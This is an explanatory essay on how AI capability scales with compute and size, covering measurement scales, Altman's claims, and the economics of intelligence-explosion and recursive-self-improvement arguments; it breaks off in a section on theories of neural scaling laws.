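# Returns to scaling a cognitive system: sublinear, logarithmic and threshold models of capability versus size

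## What counts as size, and what counts as capability

A cognitive system is anything that takes in information and uses it to solve problems, such as a brain, a chess program, or a language model like the one behind ChatGPT. Its returns to scale are the extra capability that comes with extra size. If a company trains a model with ten times the computing power it used for the last one, the new model might do twice as much, ten times as much, or hardly any more, or it might do something the old model could not do at all. There is no agreed general answer to how much more a larger system can do, although a lot of money and forecasts of how quickly a human-level machine could become one far above that level depend on the answer. People disagree partly about the facts and partly because the question is ambiguous, since "ten times larger" can refer to several quantities and "how much more" has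 no unit until somebody picks one.

### The kinds of size

A neural network, the type of program behind nearly all current AI, is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers called parameters. The network learns from data, which for a language model is mostly text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to adjust the parameters. Inference compute is the number used to run the finished model, and it rises when the model writes out more intermediate reasoning before it answers or makes many attempts at one problem. For brains, researchers usually count neurons, though a synapse, the junction between two neurons, is more like a parameter.

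In a network that uses all its parameters on every token, training compute is proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. Training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the text therefore takes a hundred times the compute. If compute grows only tenfold and the increase is split evenly, parameters and tokens each grow by a factor of about 3.2. So a capability curve that looks steep when plotted against parameters can look shallow when plotted against compute.

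Many charts of AI progress use effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that training compute was growing about 4-fold a year, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Together, these mean effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year. A plot of capability over time therefore combines the returns to size with improvements that a developer could have had without any growth in size.

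A language model gets its abilities in two main stages. In pretraining, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The pretraining loss (also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity) is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts whole tasks, such as solving a maths problem or repairing software. A checker scores each attempt, and an algorithm makes the choices in the high-scoring attempts more probable. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki treats pretraining as the stage that creates the intelligence, and reinforcement learning as one of several ways to draw it out for particular uses. Extra compute can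 go into either stage. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the reinforcement learning of its model MAI-Thinking-1 to sustain log-linear gains over many thousands of steps.

### Candidate functions

Let $s$ be the size of a system relative to some starting point, so $s = 10$ means ten times as large. The constants in this table are arbitrary, chosen only to keep the numbers readable.

| Function | Formula | $s=1$ | $s=10$ | $s=100$ | $s=1{,}000$ |
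|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $s$ | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Power below one | $s^{0.5}$ | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| Logarithmic | $1+\log_{10}s$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Power law falling to a floor | $1+s^{-0.3}$ | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| Sigmoid | $1/(1+e^{3-2\log_{10}s})$ | 5% | 27% | 73% | 95% |
| Step | 0 below $s=50$, then 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The square root and the logarithm are both sublinear, meaning that doubling the size less than doubles the output. But a thousandfold increase in size multiplies the square root by 32 and the logarithm by only 4. The falling power law describes an error, so lower is better. Its general form is $L = E + A s^{-\alpha}$, where $E$ is the irreducible loss, the part that no model could remove because text is partly unpredictable. With the constants above, each tenfold increase in size halves the error above $E$. The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve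 that rises from a low level to a ceiling. The step is the extreme case of a threshold model, in which capability stays near zero until size passes a critical value and then rises sharply.

Some of these are hard to tell apart over a limited range. A power of 1/20 gives 1, 1.12, 1.26 and 1.41 at the four sizes in the table, so each tenfold increase adds 0.12, then 0.14, then 0.15. With a little noise in the measurements, that is hard to distinguish from a logarithm. The two separate clearly only far outside the measured range, where the power eventually exceeds the logarithm by any given margin. Forecasters usually care about that range.

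The distinction between total and marginal returns also matters. Total returns are everything gained since the start, and marginal returns are the rate of gain per unit of added size. Under the logarithm, the marginal return at $s = 1{,}000$ is a thousandth of that at $s = 1$, but the total has no ceiling. The same curve can therefore have sharply diminishing marginal returns and unlimited total gains.

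The sigmoid accelerates only when size is plotted on a logarithmic axis. Successive tenfold increases in size add 22, 46 and 22 percentage points, but the first adds 9 units of size and the second adds 90, so the gain per unit falls from about 2.5 points to about 0.5. Most charts of AI performance use a logarithmic axis for compute. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it showed accuracy on a hard mathematics competition rising in a nearly straight line on such an axis. Ord points out that a straight line there means compute must grow exponentially for accuracy to rise steadily. Computer scientists normally take that relation as a sign that a method is close to brute force.

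### The same games on three scales

So far, "capability" has been a number without a unit. Games illustrate the effect of giving it one, because conversions between units are exact in games.

Elo is a rating scale, devised for chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. Ignoring draws, a player rated $D$ points above an opponent has odds of $10^{D/400}$ to one of winning. Suppose a game-playing program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 400 Elo points each time its compute increases tenfold.

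| Compute | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 100 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The same program's returns to compute are logarithmic if measured in Elo, linear if measured in the odds of winning, and level off toward a ceiling if measured in the share of games won. The odds are linear in compute here because each tenfold increase in compute adds 400 Elo points. In general, a gain of $k$ points per tenfold increase makes the odds proportional to $C^{k/400}$, where $C$ is compute, so with a gain of 200 points the odds would grow as the square root of compute.

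The odds scale is called Bradley–Terry strength. If two players have strengths $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, the first wins with probability $\gamma_1/(\gamma_1+\gamma_2)$. Studies of self-taught programs for the board games Hex, Connect Four and Pentago found that Elo rises with the logarithm of training compute. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that playing strength therefore follows a power law in compute. The same result can be described as logarithmic or as a power law, depending on whether capability is measured in Elo or in Bradley–Terry strength.

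Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, work out one consequence of this. Suppose two developers' effective compute $C$ grows exponentially, one's by a factor $a$ each year and the other's by a larger factor $b$. On any scale with a ceiling, such as the share of games won, the gap between them eventually shrinks to nothing. On a logarithmic scale, if they start equal, the gap is $t\log(b/a)$ after $t$ years and grows forever. The boundary between these cases is $\log\log C$, a scale on which the gap settles at a constant. So whether small developers catch up with large ones can depend on the scale alone. Their example of catching up is chess, where engines may go on improving without limit, but any cheap smartphone now beats a world champion, so further improvement is worth nothing to someone who only wants to beat world champions. The theorem describes the long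 run, and on a scale with a ceiling the gap widens before it closes and may take a long time to close.

A change of unit can turn any smoothly rising curve into any other, so a claim that a curve is linear or logarithmic always depends on the unit. But a truly flat stretch stays flat and a true jump stays a jump, so a strict threshold claim ("below this size, nothing at all") does not depend on the unit.

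### Which scales have meaningful intervals

In measurement theory, an ordinal scale only ranks things. On an interval scale, equal differences also mean equal amounts, as with degrees Celsius, and a ratio scale adds a true zero, as with length. Describing the shape of returns to scale requires at least an interval scale, because stretching an ordinal scale unevenly changes the shape but preserves the ranking.

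Percent correct on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) mostly isn't a ratio scale, though it looks like one. The number of right answers is real, but it depends on which questions somebody chose. Vaintrob's *AI Benchmarking Has a Y-Axis Problem* uses the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A jump of 20 points there means 60 more solved problems, which could reflect a broad advance in mathematical ability or one new trick that solves 60 similar problems. Either would produce the same score. If the designers had included more problems of middling difficulty, the same series of models would have produced a different curve.

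The ceiling at 100% distorts the curve too, and here one can say more exactly how. Fogelson and colleagues, building on earlier work by Schaeffer and others, suppose that a question requires $T$ correct tokens in a row, and that the model gets each one right with probability $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the loss above its floor. Accuracy is then $e^{-LT}$. If loss falls as a power of compute, $L = AC^{-\alpha}$, accuracy traces an S-shape against the logarithm of compute. When errors are rare, the error rate $\epsilon$ is about $LT$, which gives

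$$\log(1/\epsilon) \approx \alpha\log C - \log(AT).$$

The left-hand side counts, up to a constant, the "nines" of reliability: 99%, 99.9%, 99.99%. It rises with the logarithm of compute and never levels off. The same test answers therefore give one curve that saturates and another that doesn't, and which one matters depends on whether the user can tolerate one error in a hundred. The derivation is idealised, since real answers can be worded in many ways and errors on successive tokens are not independent, but it explains why a benchmark can look saturated while the models tested on it are still getting more reliable at a steady rate.

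Pretraining loss has exact units, so a given drop always means the same drop in average surprise at the next token. But equal drops probably don't mean equal gains in ability. On OpenAI's main test data, Pachocki puts GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, at about 0.99 and GPT-4, which could make productive use of step-by-step reasoning, at about 0.91. Nobody could have inferred that difference in ability from the 0.08 difference in loss. In a passage quoted in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki also says the lowest achievable loss is unknown, and expects smaller and smaller drops to correspond to larger and larger leaps in intelligence as models approach it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that loss covers only the pretraining stage and that losses aren't comparable between models that split text into tokens differently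 or learn from different data.

There is also no settled way to convert loss into a measure of capability. Ord defines "accuracy" as the reciprocal of loss. On OpenAI's early scaling-law fit, this accuracy grows as the 20th root of compute, so doubling it takes about a million times the compute. If capability is instead defined as the negative logarithm of loss, the same fit shows it growing logarithmically with compute.

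IQ works much like a ranking. Test designers convert raw scores to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so the steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are equal only by convention. Someone with an IQ of 150 is not one and a half times as clever as the average person. The problem is worse for AI, because a model's skills don't rise and fall together the way human skills do. *There Is No IQ for AI* argues that well-known graphs of AI progress have an axis of this general kind, but that no one can name the quantity on it. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a more careful measure similar to IQ. It infers a single score for each model from its results on many benchmarks, using the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The intervals between its scores also depend on an assumption about the curve that connects ability to benchmark scores.

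Elo has meaningful intervals because a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds anywhere on the scale, to the extent that the Elo model fits. But the points measure winning within one pool of players, and outside games people rarely want a system for winning.

Task length is measured in minutes, so it is a ratio scale. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. Suppose that a task consists of $n$ steps and that the model fails at each with probability $\epsilon$. It completes half of such tasks when $(1-\epsilon)^n = 0.5$, or $n \approx 0.69/\epsilon$. At a 1% error rate the horizon is 69 steps, and at 0.1% it is about 690. Success on a single step has risen by less than a percentage point, from 99% to 99.9%, while the horizon has grown tenfold. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who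 could reasonably disagree about how much this improvement matters. One checks the model's work every few hours and wants each stretch to be correct, which it nearly always was already. The other wants to hand over ever longer projects, and can now hand over ones ten times as long. Task length may not be proportional to difficulty, however, because a somewhat harder problem can take a person many times longer, and it is not obvious that a two-hour task demands twice the ability of a one-hour task.

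Economic value is measured in money, which has both a zero and equal intervals, and it is closer to what most people care about than anything else on this list. It is also the messiest measure, because prices depend on competitors as well as on the product. In a winner-takes-all market, a seller with a tiny lead in capability can win the whole market. Revenue can therefore rise with a large technical gain, a small one, or none.

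### Logarithmic intelligence, explosive value

The best-known statement about returns to scale in AI uses two of these scales at once. In his essay *Three Observations* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first claims that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, chiefly training compute, data and inference compute. He then claims that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, and that the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". He concludes that there is no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

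The first and third claims are compatible because the first relates resources to intelligence and the third relates intelligence to value. Write $R$ for resources and $I = \log_{10} R$ for intelligence. If value were exponential in intelligence, $V = 10^{kI}$, the exponential would undo the logarithm and leave $V = R^k$, a power law in resources that is sublinear for $k$ below one, linear at one and superlinear above. Super-exponential value grows faster still. If $V = 10^{I^2}$, for example, resources of 10, 100 and 1,000 give intelligence of 1, 2 and 3, and value of 10, ten thousand and a billion. Each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, but each addition is worth far more than the one before it.

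The consistency of Altman's first and third observations doesn't make them true, and the first is weaker than it seems because Altman specifies no scale for intelligence. The essay appeals to scaling laws, but those concern prediction error, and as shown earlier, taking the reciprocal or the logarithm of the loss turns the same fit into different functions. Without a scale, "intelligence is the logarithm of resources" is close to a choice about how to label levels of intelligence. The combined claim about resources and value avoids this problem, because relabeling intelligence changes the first and third observations but not the relation between resources and value. That relation would have to be steeper than any power law for Altman's third observation to hold in full.

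The evidence on it is thin. OpenAI has published a pair of charts in which its compute and its revenue both roughly triple each year. In Tremlett and Ord (2026), *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ben West asked Ord whether such figures show value keeping pace with cost. Ord replied that they would imply an exponent almost exactly equal to one between compute and revenue, which he found too neat to believe for a relation that depends on competition, pricing and the supply of new customers. He thinks it more likely that revenue determines how much compute the company can afford, and doubts that ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought in ten times the revenue. Even if the exponent is one, returns are only linear, which is much weaker than what Altman describes. Revenue also differs from social value, since customers keep part of the benefit. Ord does accept that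 financial returns could rise faster than linearly with resources, and *The Scaling Paradox* notes that this would explain a market with a few companies each investing as much as it can.

*Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence*, a note by the forecasting project AI Impacts, makes the same point about units with a hypothetical case. Suppose doubling the hardware adds 20 IQ points. Measured in IQ, the returns are logarithmic. But 20 points above the cleverest human might be enough to make progress in areas of science where thousands of researchers have made none, and the returns measured in discoveries would then be much better than exponential.

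In its note, AI Impacts examines how performance $p$ changes when roughly the same algorithm runs on more hardware $h$, and why this would matter when AI reaches human level. If returns are better than linear, then once a machine matches a human worker at the same cost, a machine at twice the cost performs more than twice as well, and one at 64 times the cost might be almost beyond comparison. Machines could also become competitive before they match a person at equal cost, once a system a thousand times as expensive as a person does the work of a thousand people. AI Impacts gives this as one reason some people expect AI to move quickly from below human level to far above it.

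Linear returns are the natural dividing line because anyone with twice as much hardware could run two copies of the old system instead of one larger system. Two copies do twice as much of any work that divides up neatly, so for that work the larger system is the better use of the hardware only when returns are more than linear. This comparison fails for the scientific problem in the hypothetical case, where no number of the smaller minds would ever make the discovery.

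## Arguments about what more cognition would yield

A more capable system can help design its successor, in which case the returns to size affect how fast size grows. Mathematicians and philosophers argued for decades about where this feedback loop would lead before anyone could measure any part of it. Economists have since turned the argument into fairly simple equations, but the numbers that go into them are in dispute.

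### From Turing's pile to Chalmers's thesis

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing compared minds to a nuclear pile. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but above a critical size the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds were "subcritical", meaning that an idea put to one of them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. A few are "supercritical", and an idea put to one of these may grow into a whole theory. Turing asked whether a machine could be supercritical too. This is a threshold model, but the threshold is in the number of ideas each idea produces, and the analogy leaves open how that number depends on the size of the mind.

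Turing's machine produces ideas but doesn't rebuild itself. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, added self-improvement to the argument in 1965. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes the passage in full. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

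The conclusion follows only with a premise about how much better each machine is than the one before it. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, the next gain is 5%, and the gains keep halving. Every machine designs a better one, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. If the gain stays at 10%, the machine produced after 73 rounds is about a thousand times better than the first.

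In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers named the missing premise the proportionality thesis. The thesis is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thought that, if anything, a 10% increase would lead to an increase of more than 10% in the next generation. He gave the example of Turing, who he said had only slightly more design ability than an average person but designed a computer, where the average person would have designed nothing of importance.

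Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, raises two objections to that example. First, the example is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the proportion holds through a long series of machines. Second, it switches between intelligence and design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but still unable to design a computer. Both objections seem right, and they leave the thesis unsupported but not refuted.

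### Returns on reinvestment

Yudkowsky, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recast the question as one about investment, asking how much cognitive work a system gets back from the cognitive work it puts into a larger brain, a faster one or a better design. He illustrated this with the multiplication factor $k$ of a reactor, the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to. In the first self-sustaining pile, in Chicago in 1942, $k$ was 1.0006, and the neutron count took two minutes to double only because 0.6% of the neutrons come out late. If the promptly emitted neutrons alone had given a $k$ of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on the delay between generations as well as on the return.

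Yudkowsky set out three positions, which he regarded as points on a spectrum:

- **$k$ below one, a fizzle.** Most interesting problems in computer science need exponentially more computing for a linear gain. An AI that spends $w$ units of work on itself gets back $\log(w)$, then $\log(w+\log(w))$ on reinvesting, and so on. With $w=1{,}000$ and natural logarithms, that gives 6.908, then 6.915, and then hardly any change.
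- **$k$ slightly above one.** The world economy is full of clever agents who reinvest what they discover, and it has grown roughly exponentially. AI would speed this up gradually, since no single AI would contribute more than a small part.
- **$k$ far above one.** Humans have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in larger brains or faster neurons, and an AI could. Yudkowsky, who defends a version of this view, adds that the steps from earlier hominids to modern humans did not take exponentially more natural selection.

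The fizzle in this calculation depends on adding only the latest return to the original $w$ in each round, as if the AI had worked once and then stopped. If the returns accumulate instead, growth continues, though it may be extremely slow.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) put the matter as a ratio, which Thorstad examines in detail:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

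Here $I$ is intelligence, optimization power is the quality-weighted design effort applied to the system, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If the system does its own design work, so that optimization power equals $I$, growth is exponential when recalcitrance is constant, linear when it rises in proportion to $I$, and hyperbolic when it falls as $1/I$. Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity in finite time. In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

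### One returns function, two growth paths

Logarithmic returns to compute don't determine whether an intelligence explosion would occur. Let $I = \ln C$, where $C$ is compute, and consider two ways intelligence could lead to more compute.

Suppose intelligence sets the percentage rate at which compute grows, so $dC/dt = C\cdot I$. Because $dI/dt = (1/C)\,dC/dt$, the $C$ cancels and $dI/dt = I$, so intelligence grows exponentially and compute grows faster than exponentially. Now suppose intelligence sets only the amount of compute added per unit of time, so $dC/dt = I$. Then $dI/dt = I/C = I e^{-I}$, which soon becomes tiny. Both loops in the table start at $I=1$, in arbitrary units of time.

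| Compute $C$ | Intelligence $I$ | Time to reach it if $dC/dt = C\cdot I$ | Time to reach it if $dC/dt = I$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 176 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 2.6 | 78,600 |

The returns function is the same in both columns. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance is constant in the fast loop and $e^I$ in the slow one. The fast loop resembles a designer whose discoveries make every existing machine some percentage more effective, while the slow one resembles a builder who adds machines one by one. Each result follows algebraically from its assumption, but most of the disagreement is about which assumption better describes AI development, and algebra can't settle that.

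### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad argues against the claim that intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Because fast growth usually stops, he thinks the claim is improbable enough at the outset to need very strong evidence. For example, world population grew exponentially or even hyperbolically for much of the twentieth century, and a well-known 1960 model implied that it would be infinite by 2026. The projections Thorstad cites have it levelling off at around 11 billion.

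He also argues that good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones are gone. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. In semiconductors, research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept chips improving only by spending far more on research. He thinks using AI to do the research wouldn't help much, since the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who looks for them.

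The semiconductor case can also support the opposite conclusion, because diminishing returns are compatible with acceleration if they diminish slowly enough. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 makes about 21.5 doublings of capacity. If research effort rose 18-fold over that period, it doubled about 4.2 times, so each doubling of effort yielded about five doublings of capacity. Had the chips themselves supplied the research effort, effort would have grown much faster than the problem got harder. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, cite estimates of about seven doublings per doubling of effort for computing hardware in general and about five for graphics chips. They warn that both may be too high because factory experience and economies of scale also cut costs.

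Thorstad also objects that both algorithms and hardware face limits. If a tenth of an algorithm's running time can't be reduced, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster. Physics constrains hardware, and the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across. Eth and Davidson accept that limits exist but see no reason why they should lie just above human ability, since humans are only the first species on Earth able to do science. They estimate that a human brain performs about $10^{24}$ operations from birth to adulthood. At the time, developers were already using close to $10^{26}$ operations to train the largest AI models. If the brain estimate is roughly right, training could become far more efficient before it matched the brain.

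Thorstad's last objection, the most directly relevant to returns to size, is that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. The number of transistors in a circuit grew from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He invites his opponents to name a measure that does rise exponentially.

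There are now some candidates for a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. A linear gain in Elo is an exponential gain in Bradley–Terry strength. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the time horizon of leading models on software and research tasks has doubled every four to seven months. One can doubt that either quantity measures intelligence, but the same doubt applies to Elo. Thorstad is right that if returns are logarithmic, exponential growth in intelligence needs faster-than-exponential growth in compute, or in whatever takes its place. The fast loop in the table assumes such growth, and a defender of the explosion has to give a reason to expect it.

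### The condition for a software-driven acceleration

The usual reason is that software can improve faster than hardware. Chip factories take years to build, but a better algorithm makes all existing chips more effective at once. Eth and Davidson therefore hold hardware fixed and suppose that AI systems can do all the work of AI research. They count everything except the hardware as software, including training methods, data and the tools built around a model.

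The model comes from the economist Charles Jones. In the form given in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, it is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

- $A$ is the efficiency of software, for example the hours of human-equivalent research that a given amount of computing yields.
- $E$ is research effort.
- $\theta$ is a constant that sets the overall pace.
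- $\beta$ measures how much harder further improvements become as $A$ rises.
- $\lambda$ measures the returns to adding researchers at the same moment. It is below one if they duplicate each other's work.

Once AI does all the research, effort is $E = cA$, where $c$ is the fixed stock of compute. The growth rate becomes $\theta c^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$, which rises with $A$ if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. In terms of the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$, progress accelerates if $r$ is above one, stays exponential if it equals one, and slows down if it is below one. When effort and efficiency both grow steadily, $r$ also equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort, so researchers can estimate it from the history of human research.

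Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and the first doubling of software takes a month. Each doubling requires multiplying cumulative research by $2^{1/r}$ and leaves the automated workforce twice as large, so the next doubling takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long. With $r=3$ the factor is 0.63, and the doublings take about 30, 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Infinitely many would fit into 81 days, so some physical limit must push $r$ down before then. With $r=0.7$ the factor is 1.35, and the doublings take about 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days.

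The second case is a fizzle by definition, but software improves about 30-fold in the first year. Eth and Davidson guess that this is roughly comparable to the current yearly improvement from all sources. The value of $r$ determines only whether successive doublings get faster or slower, not by how much. With $\lambda=0.5$ and $\beta=1/6$, $r$ is still 3, but each doubling takes 79% as long as the last instead of 63%.

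Eth and Davidson count any capability improvement as a "doubling" of software if it helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies would, so they don't need a unit for intelligence. This works as long as enough copies can always do the work of a more capable system.

### Estimates of r

Most of the estimates come from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), the paper behind Epoch AI's article. Eth and Davidson collect them and add a rough one for algorithms in general.

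| Field | Central estimate of $r$ |
|---|---|
| US economy as a whole | 0.25 to 0.32 |
| Computer chess (the Stockfish engine) | 0.83 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general, on large datasets | about 4 |

Chess has by far the best data. The Stockfish project estimates the Elo gain from every update, and Epoch AI converts this into an equivalent gain in computing time. The number of tests run on proposed changes measures effort. The resulting estimate of returns to effort has a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be above one.

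For each of the next four fields, the estimate uses a single average growth rate for output and the number of people publishing papers as a proxy for effort. The 5th to 95th percentile range for computer vision is 0.8 to 2.4. The vision and reinforcement learning figures also measure the computing or data needed for training, whereas the equation concerns the cost of running a finished system. So the best-measured field falls just short of the threshold, and the estimates above the threshold have the weakest support.

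Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software as a whole is about 1 to 4. They reach it partly by raising the estimates by up to a factor of two for improvements made after training, and plausibly by another factor of two for capability gains that efficiency data don't capture. Raising the estimates is reasonable in both cases, but the size of each increase is largely a matter of judgement.

### Would a shortage of compute stop the loop?

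All of these estimates come from periods in which computing power was growing quickly, and AI researchers use computing power to run experiments. Some of the credit that $r$ gives to researchers may belong to their machines. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the answer depends on the elasticity of substitution $\sigma$, which measures how easily thinking can replace experiments. In the notation used above, the condition for an explosion takes three forms:

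- If thinking can easily replace experiments ($\sigma>1$), the condition is still $r>1$.
- In the intermediate case ($\sigma=1$), it becomes $r(1-\gamma)>1$, where $\gamma$ is the weight of compute in research.
- If research needs both in fairly fixed proportions ($\sigma<1$), an explosion requires $\beta<0$, which means ideas must get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers alone could then have caused an explosion.

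One attempt to estimate $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the firms shifted strongly toward it. Taken at face value, this gives $\sigma = 2.58$, which would mean that compute and labour are easy to substitute for each other.

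Whitfill and Wu then supposed that what matters is the number of experiments a firm can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models kept growing, so the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. The same 27 observations then give an estimate of $\sigma=-0.10$. The model does not allow a negative $\sigma$, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra thinking is useless without extra experiments. The data are also poor. Lacking better figures, Whitfill and Wu set research compute at one third of training compute for every firm in every year.

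Eth and Davidson give several reasons to expect that researchers could work around limits on compute for experiments. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Small experiments can predict the results of large ones, as when OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Abundant AI labour could also design experiments more carefully and stop unpromising ones early. But the first reason is much weaker if every useful experiment must be near the size of the latest model, because better algorithms would also help to train larger models, and the experiments would have to grow to match.

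*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* takes the intermediate case and gives compute a weight of about two-thirds, which divides the effective return by three and puts it below one. But an $r$ above three, which is within Eth and Davidson's range, would still keep the effective return above one, so even a fairly severe compute bottleneck doesn't settle whether a software intelligence explosion would happen.

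### Recent calibrations

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow fails if ideas become harder to find quickly enough or if some input runs short. They measure the loop in which AI speeds up AI research with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which has risen roughly with the logarithm of compute. By their figures, a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points. They assume that a given percentage increase in research effort brings the same percentage increase in algorithmic efficiency. Under that assumption, the loop sustains itself if each extra ECI point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain per point has been roughly 9% since coding agents launched, and that it is rising.

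This is a more realistic form of the fast loop from the earlier table. The returns to compute are logarithmic, and the outcome depends on how much each added point speeds up research. The conclusion is sensitive to the assumed growth in algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, but they also list an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year. With that estimate and no other changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the same 9% would exceed it.

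A one-time speed-up wouldn't settle the question either. According to Zvi, the evaluator METR estimated that as of October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Adding a large supply of AI labour can produce that speed-up even when $r$ is below one.

Tadepalli questions the assumption that more copies can make up for less ability. The standard equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model separates efficiency, the research output per unit of compute on tasks that AI can do, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans eventually limit progress, while improving only capability spreads a fixed stock of compute over more and more tasks. Efficiency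 and capability each have their own version of $r$, and an explosion requires both to be above one.

Tadepalli estimates the return on capability at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and the return on efficiency at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of simulations that draw inputs from their possible ranges. The speed of efficiency progress matters more than all the other inputs combined. No explosion occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress, while one occurs in 85% of the fastest fifth. Published estimates of that speed differ by a factor of about ten. The model leaves out training and experiments, so the 49% also depends on there being enough compute for both.

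## Theories that derive the shape of a learning curve

The equations for self-improving AI take the returns to size as an input. Since about 2020, physicists and computer scientists have tried to derive one such curve, for prediction error, from more basic facts about data and networks. Experiments had shown that the error of a well-trained network falls toward a floor roughly as a power of the number of parameters or the amount of data. A theory should explain why the curve is a power law and what sets the exponent $\alpha$, which determines how much a tenfold increase in either quantity reduces the error above that floor. Some of the theories concern parameters and others concern data, so they aren't all competing explanations.

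### Ever finer approximation

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start from the textbook problem of approximating a smooth function of $d$ inputs. They divide the input space into small cubes with sides of length $s$ and fit a linear function in each.

1. Filling the space takes $N = s^{-d}$ cubes. Each piece needs its own few parameters, so $N$ also measures the number of parameters.
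2. A linear piece can match the function's slope but not its curvature, so it misses by an amount proportional to $s^2$.
3. If the loss is the squared error, it is proportional to $s^4$. Cross-entropy behaves the same way above its floor, because it also grows with the square of a small error.
4. Since $s = N^{-1/d}$, the loss falls as $N^{-4/d}$.

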